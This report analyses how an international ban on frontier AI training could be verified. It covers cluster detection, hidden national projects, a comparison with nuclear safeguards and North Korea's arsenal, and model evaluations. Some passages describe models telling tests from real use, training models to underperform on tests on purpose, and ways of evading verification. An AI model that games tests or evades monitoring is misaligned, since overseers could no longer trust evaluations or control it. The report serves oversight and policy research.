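A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own one. Scher and colleagues calculated how quickly clusters of different sizes would reach the two main limits, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and chips that are busy half the time. They also set out when the coalition should be monitoring clusters of each size, and which detection methods would work.

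| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for monitoring | Value of satellite and aerial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 | None |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never | None |

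The row for 100 chips is the most worrying, because such a cluster could complete a banned run in four months and is about the size at which the team expects clusters to become quite difficult to find. The team thinks intelligence agencies can probably locate data centers with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but is unsure about those with 1,000. Enforcing the ban would therefore require finding clusters too small to see from above, even on the day the treaty takes effect.

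Inspectors would depend on sales records and informants for those. Chip makers and server companies record who bought what. Data centers need technicians, suppliers and researchers, any of whom might talk, and the draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum. Sales records don't cover everything, though. The team estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

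The timetable is also slow compared with the faster estimates of algorithmic progress. States would have 120 days to register all their clusters, but the team expects the search for unreported clusters of 16 to 100 chips to take about two years. If algorithms improved 10× a year, the whole hundredfold margin would be gone by then, and a 16-chip cluster could do in a week what takes it two years today.

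If one country suspects another of hiding a site, it can ask for a challenge inspection. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and each country can face up to 20 inspections a year. But the council has to approve each one by consensus, so either China or the United States could block an inspection on its own soil. Blocking one would look suspicious, and the draft lets countries respond to credible evidence of a violation with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force, but they would be acting without the inspection that was supposed to settle the suspicion.

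Much of the technical work on verification deals with the easier problem of checking what known chips are doing. Security features built into chips, or monitoring devices attached to them, could show whether a declared data center is training a new model or only running existing ones. Neither would reveal an undeclared data center, but both would help indirectly, because a state that trusts its readings from declared sites can concentrate its inspectors and spies on the search for others. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that near-term research and policy changes could make agreements easier to reach by reducing the cost of verification and the security concerns it raises. MIRI's team relies on an estimate that robust on-chip features may take another two to five years to develop.

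### Restricting research

If inspectors can't keep lowering the limits, the alternative is to slow the progress that makes them less effective. The MIRI draft bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI systems more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers more efficient chips and methods for training across many scattered sites. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, stays legal.

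Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think they are unavoidable. Besides steady progress, they worry about sudden jumps that would give the coalition little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at 3× a year. A different approach to AI might not need large amounts of compute, and then no limit on training runs would stop it.

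The arithmetic supports them if the halt has to last for decades. A hundredfold margin would last 20 years only if progress slowed to about 1.26× a year. At 3× a year for 20 years, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 3.5 billion, and a single H100 could match the result of today's 10²⁴ FLOP run in under a second. Progress would surely hit some physical or mathematical limit long before that, but treaty designers can't count on it.

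It is much less clear that a ban on research would work. The team estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps only hundreds of people are critical to building frontier models. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many by interviewing them, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. The team concedes that a small secret effort might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Barnett's catalog of past innovations supports this, since about half of them would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s.

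A ban could still slow a hidden project if it stopped researchers from publishing. The project would then have to make its own discoveries, with fewer people and chips than the whole field has today. If that cut algorithmic progress from 10× to 2× a year, the hundredfold margin would last 6.6 years instead of two.

The restrictions also have serious drawbacks. They would give governments the power to watch scientists and punish them for publishing. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian state could misuse this power, but argue that letting one company or government build superintelligence would concentrate power even more. Users of permitted AI would lose out too, because the efficiency gains that help a hidden project also make ordinary services cheaper. If researchers stopped publishing, a monitor would also know less about what small clusters can do.

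The United States tried something similar when it used its arms export rules to hold back private work on cryptography until 1996, but it failed to contain the RSA algorithm.

The agreement also depends on taking effect before anyone trains a model that can do much of the work of AI research. After that, controlling training would no longer be enough, because a hidden project could use a copy of the model to look for better methods. The team wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of this. That assumption is weaker now that AI appears to be speeding up Anthropic's model development considerably.

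### A hidden project in *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts that some chips will stay hidden and tries to make sure they don't matter. It describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Both countries would trace their existing chips, move them to data centers the other side can audit, and place inspectors in the factories that make new ones. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities.

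The group's analysis of hidden projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's effort and America's enforcement are competent. It estimates that China could set aside between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, though American intelligence might well have ambiguous evidence. The median estimate, before allowing for detection, was 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

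In the version of the story with a hidden project, that project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them go to AI research and development. The hidden project has about 1/400 of the world's compute, or about 1/200 of what the declared projects use for research.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a writer who contributed to the scenario but speaks only for himself, gives the hidden share as 1.5%. It refers in one place to 1.5% of all existing chips and in another to 1.5% of China's. If China had a tenth of the world's compute, 1.5% of its chips would be 0.15% of the world's. A 1.5% share of 200 million H100-equivalents would be 3 million, six times as many as the hidden project has in the scenario.

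Even 500,000 H100-equivalents would be a large stock by today's standards. By the same arithmetic MIRI's team used, those chips could together perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two days. They would be slower if scattered over many sites, since pre-training needs fast connections. Still, the project could easily match the largest training runs of 2025. Under the MIRI agreement, that would be a catastrophic failure. Under Plan A, it would be tolerable because the declared projects would be so far ahead.

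A project of that size would also be hard to hide. If its chips used as much power as H100s, they would draw about 625 megawatts before cooling, nearly four times the estimated IT power of Huawei's Horinger site. Newer chips would need less. The planners think the United States would very likely detect such a project after it had started, but they are less sure of this than of their other conclusions. They expect to be very confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists, thanks to technologies such as reliable lie detectors and AI audits that protect secrets, which don't yet exist in the form the plan needs.

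### Chips don't leak, but algorithms do

Plan A's main defense against a hidden project is to build many more data centers while deliberately slowing research on algorithms. Suppose the two governments let their declared projects increase effective compute a hundredfold. If the increase comes from better algorithms and the hidden project learns them, its effective compute also rises a hundredfold. The gap stays at 200 to one, but the hidden project may now be able to build something dangerous. If the increase comes from more chips, the hidden project gains nothing, and the gap grows to 20,000 to one.

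According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculated that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. That figure depends on how well the slowdown works. By the time-gap formula, a project with a 200th of the declared research compute could match the declared projects' models of early 2029 in 4.8 years at a catch-up rate of 3× a year, or 2.3 years at 10×. It would take ten years if the compute requirement fell by only about 1.7× a year. Matching those models is easier than gaining a decisive advantage over projects that have kept growing in the meantime, so both calculations can be right. But if algorithms kept improving at their recent pace, the hidden project would have very capable models long before the decade was over.

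The hidden project's hardware would get worse over that time. AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years, and inspectors in the factories would make replacements hard to get. Waiting for methods that need less compute is a poor strategy if the chips wear out first.

Some readers of the plan doubt that it does enough to slow research. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers will probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, whatever happens to the large data centers. The commenter wanted legal penalties for spreading new methods and objected to the plan's requirement that ideas be completely open to the public. The project replied that such penalties would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and developers' safety claims.

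Another participant raised a better objection to secrecy. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, as the critic proposed, both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm, and they are the two parties best able to run a large hidden project. Secrecy would stop a small group from using the algorithm, but each government could still suspect the other of running it in secret.

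Openness also helps a hidden project, which can read whatever the declared researchers publish. But it makes surprises less likely, because everyone would know roughly what a given number of chips could do, and a cheat would gain an advantage only from methods it had invented itself. Plan A's critics have reason to worry about such methods. Years of restrained research would leave easy improvements undiscovered, and a secret team willing to ignore the rules could look for them with half a million chips. As one commenter noted, a single breakthrough would also matter more in a world that already had far more compute.

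The extra data centers are also a danger because, if the deal collapsed, their owners could quickly use them for the research that the deal had held back. A variant proposed in the same discussion would avoid this by limiting the supply of chips while letting research on algorithms continue. Its proponent thought that scarce compute would slow the research enough to gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The AI Futures Project listed the variant among about five plans it considers competitive with its own.

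The choice between them depends largely on whether good new methods require large experiments. If they do, there is less need to police ideas. If not, algorithms would keep improving under the variant while declared compute stayed low, and the hidden project would face a much smaller gap than in Plan A.

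## The comparison with nuclear material and bomb design

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. They can count a country's plutonium and enriched uranium, but they can't see how skillfully its engineers would use them. Sastry and colleagues find the nuclear precedent encouraging because export controls, inspections and careful accounting have helped keep the number of nuclear powers low. Attempts to estimate a secret arsenal from a stock of material have been much less reassuring.

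### Why inspectors count material

Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that a uranium weapon depends on. It is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes an enormous amount of work. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts the cost of separation at about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, which built the first American bombs. *Critical mass* (Wellerstein, 2015) puts the share at 80% when plutonium production is included.

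A weapon design is much easier to hide than nuclear material, since it exists in documents and in the minds of people who understand them. But a design isn't much use without the material. Sastry and colleagues cite historical research showing that access to design information has often not been enough for a country to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material.

According to Ord, the uranium bomb was simple to design but required more money and labor than any earlier industrial project, whereas for the plutonium bomb the material was comparatively cheap and the main difficulties were scientific. A country's plutonium stock is therefore good evidence of how many weapons it could make, but weaker evidence that its engineers know how to make one.

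### The significant quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, plans its inspections around a unit called the significant quantity. This is the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The main values are:

- 8 kg of plutonium
- 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235
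- 75 kg of uranium-235 contained in less enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further before using it in a weapon

These amounts are planning figures that include an allowance for material lost in processing. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that they are not the minimum a weapon needs, although people often mistake them for it. Inspectors try to visit each site often enough that nobody could remove a significant quantity between visits without their noticing.

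According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed the IAEA's numerical goals in 1977 and described them as provisional. The agency's 2022 glossary lists the same quantities.

### The argument for much lower figures

In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium*, Cochran and Paine (1995) of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the figures were dangerously out of date. They wrote that a skilled designer needs far less material, and that American designers had known this since the early 1950s. They asked the agency to cut the significant quantities about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235.

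A stock of 80 kg of plutonium is ten significant quantities by the agency's standard and 80 by Cochran and Paine's. They set their threshold low partly to leave a safety margin in case a state took small amounts from several places, so 80 is not an estimate of how many weapons the stock could make. Even so, it could be enough for several times as many weapons as the agency's figure suggests.

Outsiders could not fully check the calculation, which relied partly on conversations with weapons experts who would not be named. But American regulators had set lower thresholds of their own. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied its strictest security rules from 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the government, thought the right figure for plutonium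 was 4 kg or somewhat less.

A lower threshold would have made inspections much more demanding. Cochran and Paine give the example of a fuel plant that handles 700 kg of plutonium a year, of which about 15 kg a year seems to get stuck in the equipment. If the operators can measure the stuck material to within 10%, the uncertainty reaches 7.5 kg after five years, just under one significant quantity. The uncertainty would exceed a 1 kg threshold within the first year, and inspectors would have to ask the operators to shut down the plant and clean out the equipment.

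The head of the IAEA's safeguards department replied in September 1994 that the agency had reviewed the figures repeatedly and had never found enough reason to change them, after considering the amount and type of material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections. He also pointed out that inspectors have some chance of detecting the loss of any amount, including amounts below 8 kg.

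The agency's spokesman was blunter, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that the figures were too high, but "We are in the hands of our member states". The agency spent $68 million a year on inspections, and he thought lower thresholds could easily double that. Moore similarly estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections.

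Carson Mark, who had worked on weapons design at Los Alamos for decades, defended the old figures on technical grounds. He said that sophisticated designers could manage with less material, but it wasn't clear that terrorists could, and that announcing a lower standard would be a "self-deluding mistake". His argument is reasonable for terrorists, but it is a weaker defense of figures that also apply to Japan and Germany, which have highly developed nuclear industries.

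### Estimating North Korea's arsenal

North Korea shows how much these assumptions matter, because outsiders have been estimating its arsenal from its nuclear material for more than 30 years. US intelligence believed that the country had secretly removed fuel from its Yongbyon reactor during a 70-day shutdown in 1989 and extracted the plutonium. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *NDRC Nuclear Notebook* (2003) lists plutonium estimates of 6 to 8 kg from the State Department, 8 to 9 kg from the CIA, and as much as 24 kg from some South Korean, Japanese and Russian analysts.

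The CIA concluded that North Korea had one or possibly two weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists said the plutonium in the CIA's estimate might be enough for four or five if the designers were moderately skilled. William Perry, the US defense secretary, said during the 1994 crisis that the North Koreans could make five bombs from the estimated plutonium if they had "a very advanced technology". At the same amount of plutonium per bomb, 24 kg would have been enough for about a dozen. The full range was therefore one to about 12 weapons, with disagreement over material accounting for a factor of four and disagreement over skill for a factor of about three.

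North Korea's skill at bomb design was still uncertain in 2007, when the American estimate of the country's plutonium had grown to almost 50 kg. That is enough for about six weapons at the IAEA's standard 8 kg each, or 12 at the Department of Energy's 4 kg. The Korea Times (2007) quoted a report to the US Congress that said whether North Korea needed more or less than the IAEA's standard amounts was "a key factor".

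Later estimates come mainly from two institutes. Albright's *North Korean Nuclear Weapons Arsenal* (2023) gives the figures of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has published its own, including those in Kile and Kristensen (2017) and in Kristensen and Korda's *North Korean nuclear forces* (2022). The Seoul newspaper 메트로신문 reported SIPRI's latest figure in *北 핵탄두 1년 새 10개 늘어 60개 추정* (2026). CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026) covered two conflicting statements by politicians.

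| Date | Who made the estimate | Number of weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | CIA | 1, possibly 2 |
| 2005 | Albright's institute | 5 to 13 |
| 2017 | SIPRI | 10 to 20 |
| End of 2017 | Albright's institute | 30 to 55 |
| January 2022 | SIPRI | About 20, with material for 45 to 55 |
| End of 2022 | Albright's institute | 17 to 96, depending on the type of weapon |
| January 2026 | SIPRI | About 60 |
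| August 2026 | US President Donald Trump | 57 |
| August 2026 | South Korea's defense minister | Around 80 to 120 |

The estimate for the end of 2022 separates the two kinds of uncertainty most clearly. Albright put North Korea's plutonium at 56 to 70 kg and its weapon-grade uranium at 1,425 to 2,185 kg. The high end is 1.25 times the low end for plutonium and 1.5 times for uranium. But the highest estimate of the arsenal is 5.6 times the lowest, mostly because nobody outside North Korea knows which kinds of weapon it builds. If all the weapons are relatively simple, there could be 55 to 96. If they are all of a more powerful kind, the scarce plutonium would limit the number to between 17 and 23. A mixed arsenal would fall between these ranges.

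Albright considers the full range too wide to be useful and averages the three cases, which gives 35 to 63 weapons with a middle value of 46. The narrower range is easier to use but doesn't justify more confidence. The cases have middle values of 72, 20 and 49, and two of these lie outside the averaged range. If North Korea has settled on one kind of weapon, the average could be badly wrong.

The uncertainty about uranium also has a close parallel in AI. Albright assumes that North Korea has at least one secret enrichment plant and perhaps two, and uses records of its purchases abroad to estimate the maximum number of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) it could have. Analysts who look for hidden data centers similarly depend on records of chip sales. SIPRI estimated in 2022 that North Korea had about 20 weapons and enough material for 45 to 55. That gap resembles the one between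 the chips a country owns and those it uses to develop frontier models.

These estimates differ widely even though careful analysts made them, and nobody has been able to check them against the real arsenal.

### Chips as material and algorithms as design skill

The number of weapons a country can make is

W = M / m

where M is its stock of material and m is the amount each weapon needs. Effective compute was physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, or E = C × A. Chips correspond to the material, and 1/m, the number of weapons per kilogram, corresponds to A. A designer who learns to make do with an eighth of the material turns one kilogram into the equivalent of eight.

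The main difference is how quickly the second factor changes. The IAEA's figure and its critics' figure differed by a factor of eight, for techniques that were already about 40 years old. If the compute needed for a capability falls 3× a year, it falls eightfold in 23 months. At 10× a year, this takes 11 months, and at 60×, about six. If an AI monitor set a figure for the compute behind a dangerous capability and kept it as long as the IAEA has kept its 8 kg, the figure would be wrong by far more than a factor of eight.

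Developers also differ more from each other, and from one project to the next, than the dispute over bomb designers suggests. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread among models from the same developer, which is five times the gap between the IAEA and its critics, though the spread probably overstates the differences at the frontier.

Sastry and colleagues instead compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data center to an enrichment plant, because chips process data into a trained model. This version is better for questions about speed. Nuclear analysts use the term "breakout time" for how long a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The corresponding figure for AI is how long a cluster needs to train a model with a given capability. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 12 days. If algorithms improve 10× a year, then a year later the same cluster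 could train an equally capable model in a little over a day. An enrichment plant doesn't speed up like that unless its owner installs more or better machines.

Better machines once transformed enrichment. During the Second World War, American and Soviet teams tried centrifuges and gave up on them. After the war, small teams in both countries got them to work, and they were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord describes the improvements as relatively minor and based on existing engineering, and thinks the wartime teams had committed to a basic design too early. An inspector who expected every enrichment program to need an enormous plant like the wartime American ones would have been looking for the wrong thing. With algorithmic progress of 10× a year, AI developers would match that 50-fold gain in 20 months.

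### Whether there is a minimum

Nuclear monitors have some protection against surprises because a chain reaction needs a certain amount of material. Wellerstein explains that this critical mass varies with the conditions. Replying to a reader, he said he had found no theoretical lower limit on the size of a weapon, only practical and economic difficulties that make very small ones not worth building.

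Even so, the practical limit helps inspectors a great deal. In 1994, experts disagreed over whether to watch for 8 kg, 4 kg or 1 kg of plutonium. The IAEA could adopt the lowest of these figures, pay for the extra inspections and expect the new threshold to last.

Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Davidson and Houlden assumed that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains remain, a range whose ends differ by a factor of ten billion. Treaty designers therefore can't pick a compute limit today and be confident it will never need lowering, unless they set it so low that it covers ordinary computers.

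### What happens to a chip after it has been used

Plutonium in one weapon can't also be in another, so dividing the stock by the amount per weapon gives the maximum number of weapons. Chips can be reused, so a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents can complete three training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in one year and three more the next. To estimate what a rival has built, anyone monitoring AI needs to know both how many chips there are and how long they have been running.

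A trained model can also be copied by anyone who has its weights, whereas a second bomb requires a second batch of fissile material. Sastry and colleagues consider this one of the most serious weaknesses of the analogy. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain the fissile material, which is the expensive part, but stolen weights let someone with moderate expertise skip the expense of training. A project with hardly any chips could therefore have a frontier model.

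Chips go out of date, which helps with monitoring. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so nuclear analysts have to account for everything a country has ever produced, including whatever came out of the Yongbyon reactor in 1989. A hidden stock of chips loses value compared with the newer chips that others can buy. But better algorithms increase what old chips can do for as long as they work. If a stock lost half its chips each year while algorithms improved 3× a year, its effective compute would still grow by 50% a year.

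### What finding the hardware proves

Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium have few uses, so inspectors who find either at an undeclared site have good reason to suspect a weapons program. A hall full of AI chips could be used to train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or recommend videos. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that enriched uranium has a narrower range of possible uses than a capable model. Civilian plutonium poses a milder form of this problem. At the fuel plant that handled 700 kg a year, inspectors had to tell ordinary losses from theft.

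Nuclear material also gives off radiation, which border guards can detect and inspectors can use to identify a container's contents. Chips have no such signature, but they are easier to control at the source because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, tries to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

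The claim that design takes few resources and material takes many applies only partly to AI. Leading AI laboratories use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs, so design at the frontier also needs a lot of hardware. This gives a monitor something to look for, unless the project is copying published methods.

### Keeping the figures up to date

Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review compute thresholds at least once a year. The IAEA's experience suggests this will be difficult. Its spokesman admitted in 1994 that its figures were too high, but the agency still uses them, largely because lowering them would require member states to pay for more inspections. Governments that signed a compute treaty would also have to pay for more inspections each time they lowered a threshold.

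Analysts estimating a rival's AI could at least follow Albright and state the count separately from their assumptions about skill. Suppose satellite images suggest that a rival's cluster has performed 10²⁵ FLOP, give or take a factor of 1.4. Suppose also that the rival's private methods could be between one and five times as efficient as public ones. The cluster's effective compute, measured against public methods, is then between about 7 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chip count contributes a factor of two to that tenfold range and the unknown methods a factor of five. More satellite images could narrow the first factor, but narrowing the second would require informants inside the laboratory or a chance to test its models.

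## Measuring capability directly

An analyst who can test a rival's model doesn't have to guess how efficient the rival's methods are. A chip count gives only C, the physical compute in E = C × A, while a test score reflects compute, efficiency and whatever the developer added after pre-training. Getting access to the right model is difficult, and the four main ways of trying differ mostly in who has to cooperate.

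| Method | What the monitor observes | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models | Scores of models that anyone can buy or download | Usually nobody |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Unreleased models, internal data, staff | The developer |
| Verified tests of declared models | Proof that a particular model got a particular score | The developer and its government |
| Intelligence | Hiring, publications, leaks, internal use of AI | Nobody, or an informant |

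### Testing models that anyone can use

Once a developer sells access to a model or publishes its weights, a rival government can test it without asking permission. American government testers tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way, and British and American institutes tested Kimi K3. The results showed which skills lagged behind, information that no count of chips could have provided.

Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, though, so a tester with ordinary customer access may underestimate what they can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 on a version without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. A rival state testing a closed model could not expect the developer to provide such a version.

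A test also shows an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails enough of it. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR could not set an upper limit from the results and said it would need to develop more hard tasks. It still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research were no longer informative because its models did too well on them, according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

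When their own tests are no longer enough, evaluators have to rely on the developer for information. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) mainly used information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR supplemented this with a small amount of its own testing, for which it had ten business days of access. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

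A model's test score can go out of date without a new pre-training run. A monitor could allow for this by assuming that every tested model will soon gain as much from post-training as the first reasoning models did, but then it would classify many harmless models as dangerous. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted, so a test may not show how they behave elsewhere.

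The most serious gap in direct measurement is models that developers have not released. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be safely released. The report relied on insiders rather than published scores, so the size of the difference is unclear. It had looked smaller in July, when the strongest internal model covered by Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was only slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, which METR had already tested.

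Delaying a model's release would be enough to mislead outsiders about a company's capabilities. The best models have recently gained about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a company that kept its best model private for six months would look 7 or 8 points weaker than it was. That is nearly half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Evaluators who work with a laboratory can examine models that the public can't use. In a pilot from February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the results.

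In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that it was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The METR team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

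The terms are fairly generous. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But one of those categories covers information about the architecture of Anthropic's models, and a rival government can't see private progress of that sort from outside.

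METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest how much access matters. Anthropic's February report argued, partly from a survey about how people used Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey's sample was too small and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

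The October review dealt with misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, relying only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But they thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't sure its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version also made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

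Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review but made no redactions. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on much deeper access. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, including that research at Anthropic had sped up.

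This makes it harder for evaluators to reassure a rival state. The evaluators saw more in November than in October, but readers had to take more of it on trust. The Chinese government would have little reason to accept an American nonprofit's conclusions when Anthropic, an American company, had removed the best evidence for them. But if Anthropic had published that evidence, Chinese developers might have used it to catch up.

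American policy is moving toward more of these arrangements. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety in September. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company has until December 31 to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties for missing the deadline. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The White House is considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

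In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in laboratories, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and rules on the overall pace of development. The essay came out on November 30, about five weeks before the Democrats were due to take control of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thought this change in control could revive stalled legislation. In an earlier version of the plan, from September, the evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. Access to the training process would be especially useful to a monitor, because new methods appear there before anyone can test the resulting model.

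Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works out of a research center that also hosts AI lab staff. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Anthropic compares its scheme to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but those examiners work for the government. METR's later criticism of the risk reports is some evidence that it can be blunt with a company it knows well, though it doesn't address METR's lack of authority.

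None of these evaluators lets one state see inside another state's laboratories. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that oversees the accord, and his role is unlikely to make China more willing to admit the auditors. Amodei's September plan also called for coordination with China on safety, and the essay praises the White House for steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline depends on each side choosing to report. Even evaluators with full access to a company would not learn about a secret government project unknown to its staff.

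### Proof that a model was tested

Rivals who won't let each other's staff into their laboratories might still accept a machine-checked test. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and Harack both describe ways to confirm facts about a model without handing over its weights. Put together, their proposals would work roughly like this:

1. The developer computes a fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and registers it with the inspectors.
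2. The two sides agree on the software that will run the test. They can both inspect it, while the questions stay secret so that the developer can't train on them.
3. The model takes the test on hardware that both sides trust. This could be AI chips with built-in security features or a small data center that both countries have checked and guard together.
4. The hardware releases the score and the fingerprint, and the weights stay hidden.
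5. Devices at the developer's other data centers confirm that the model in use there has the same fingerprint.

Steps 3 and 5 are the difficult ones. Security features on the chip could give the fullest view of what it is doing, but the state being inspected might have built the chip or tampered with it. Inspectors could instead intercept the data that chips send to each other and check it against the declared work. They could also use power meters, rerunning parts of a declared job on trusted chips and checking that all the jobs together explain the site's electricity use. The last two methods use devices outside the chip that could work with existing chips, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these devices.

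Harack judged that states could not yet verify rules about data center computations but could after about five years of serious effort. That judgment already assumes that algorithmic progress is rapid and that developers can train large models across many small sites. Baker and colleagues also think it would be possible to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their proposals cover uses of thousands of chips for months, so they would not cover a 100-chip project.

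A fingerprint would reveal further training, since training changes the weights, but not new prompts, better tools or more thinking time. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out the same limit in training records. Inspectors would therefore have to either specify the tools and thinking time used in the test and check that the developer keeps to them, or test with the best tools they can find and repeat the test as tools improve.

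A valid score may also mislead. A state could train a model to do badly on the test on purpose, or combine several models that each pass on their own. Harack lists both as open-ended challenges for model evaluation. Baker and colleagues add that proving a model scored below a threshold doesn't prove that the threshold is safe. The procedure also applies only to models that a state has declared, so it has to be used alongside the search for hidden clusters.

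### People, papers and internal use

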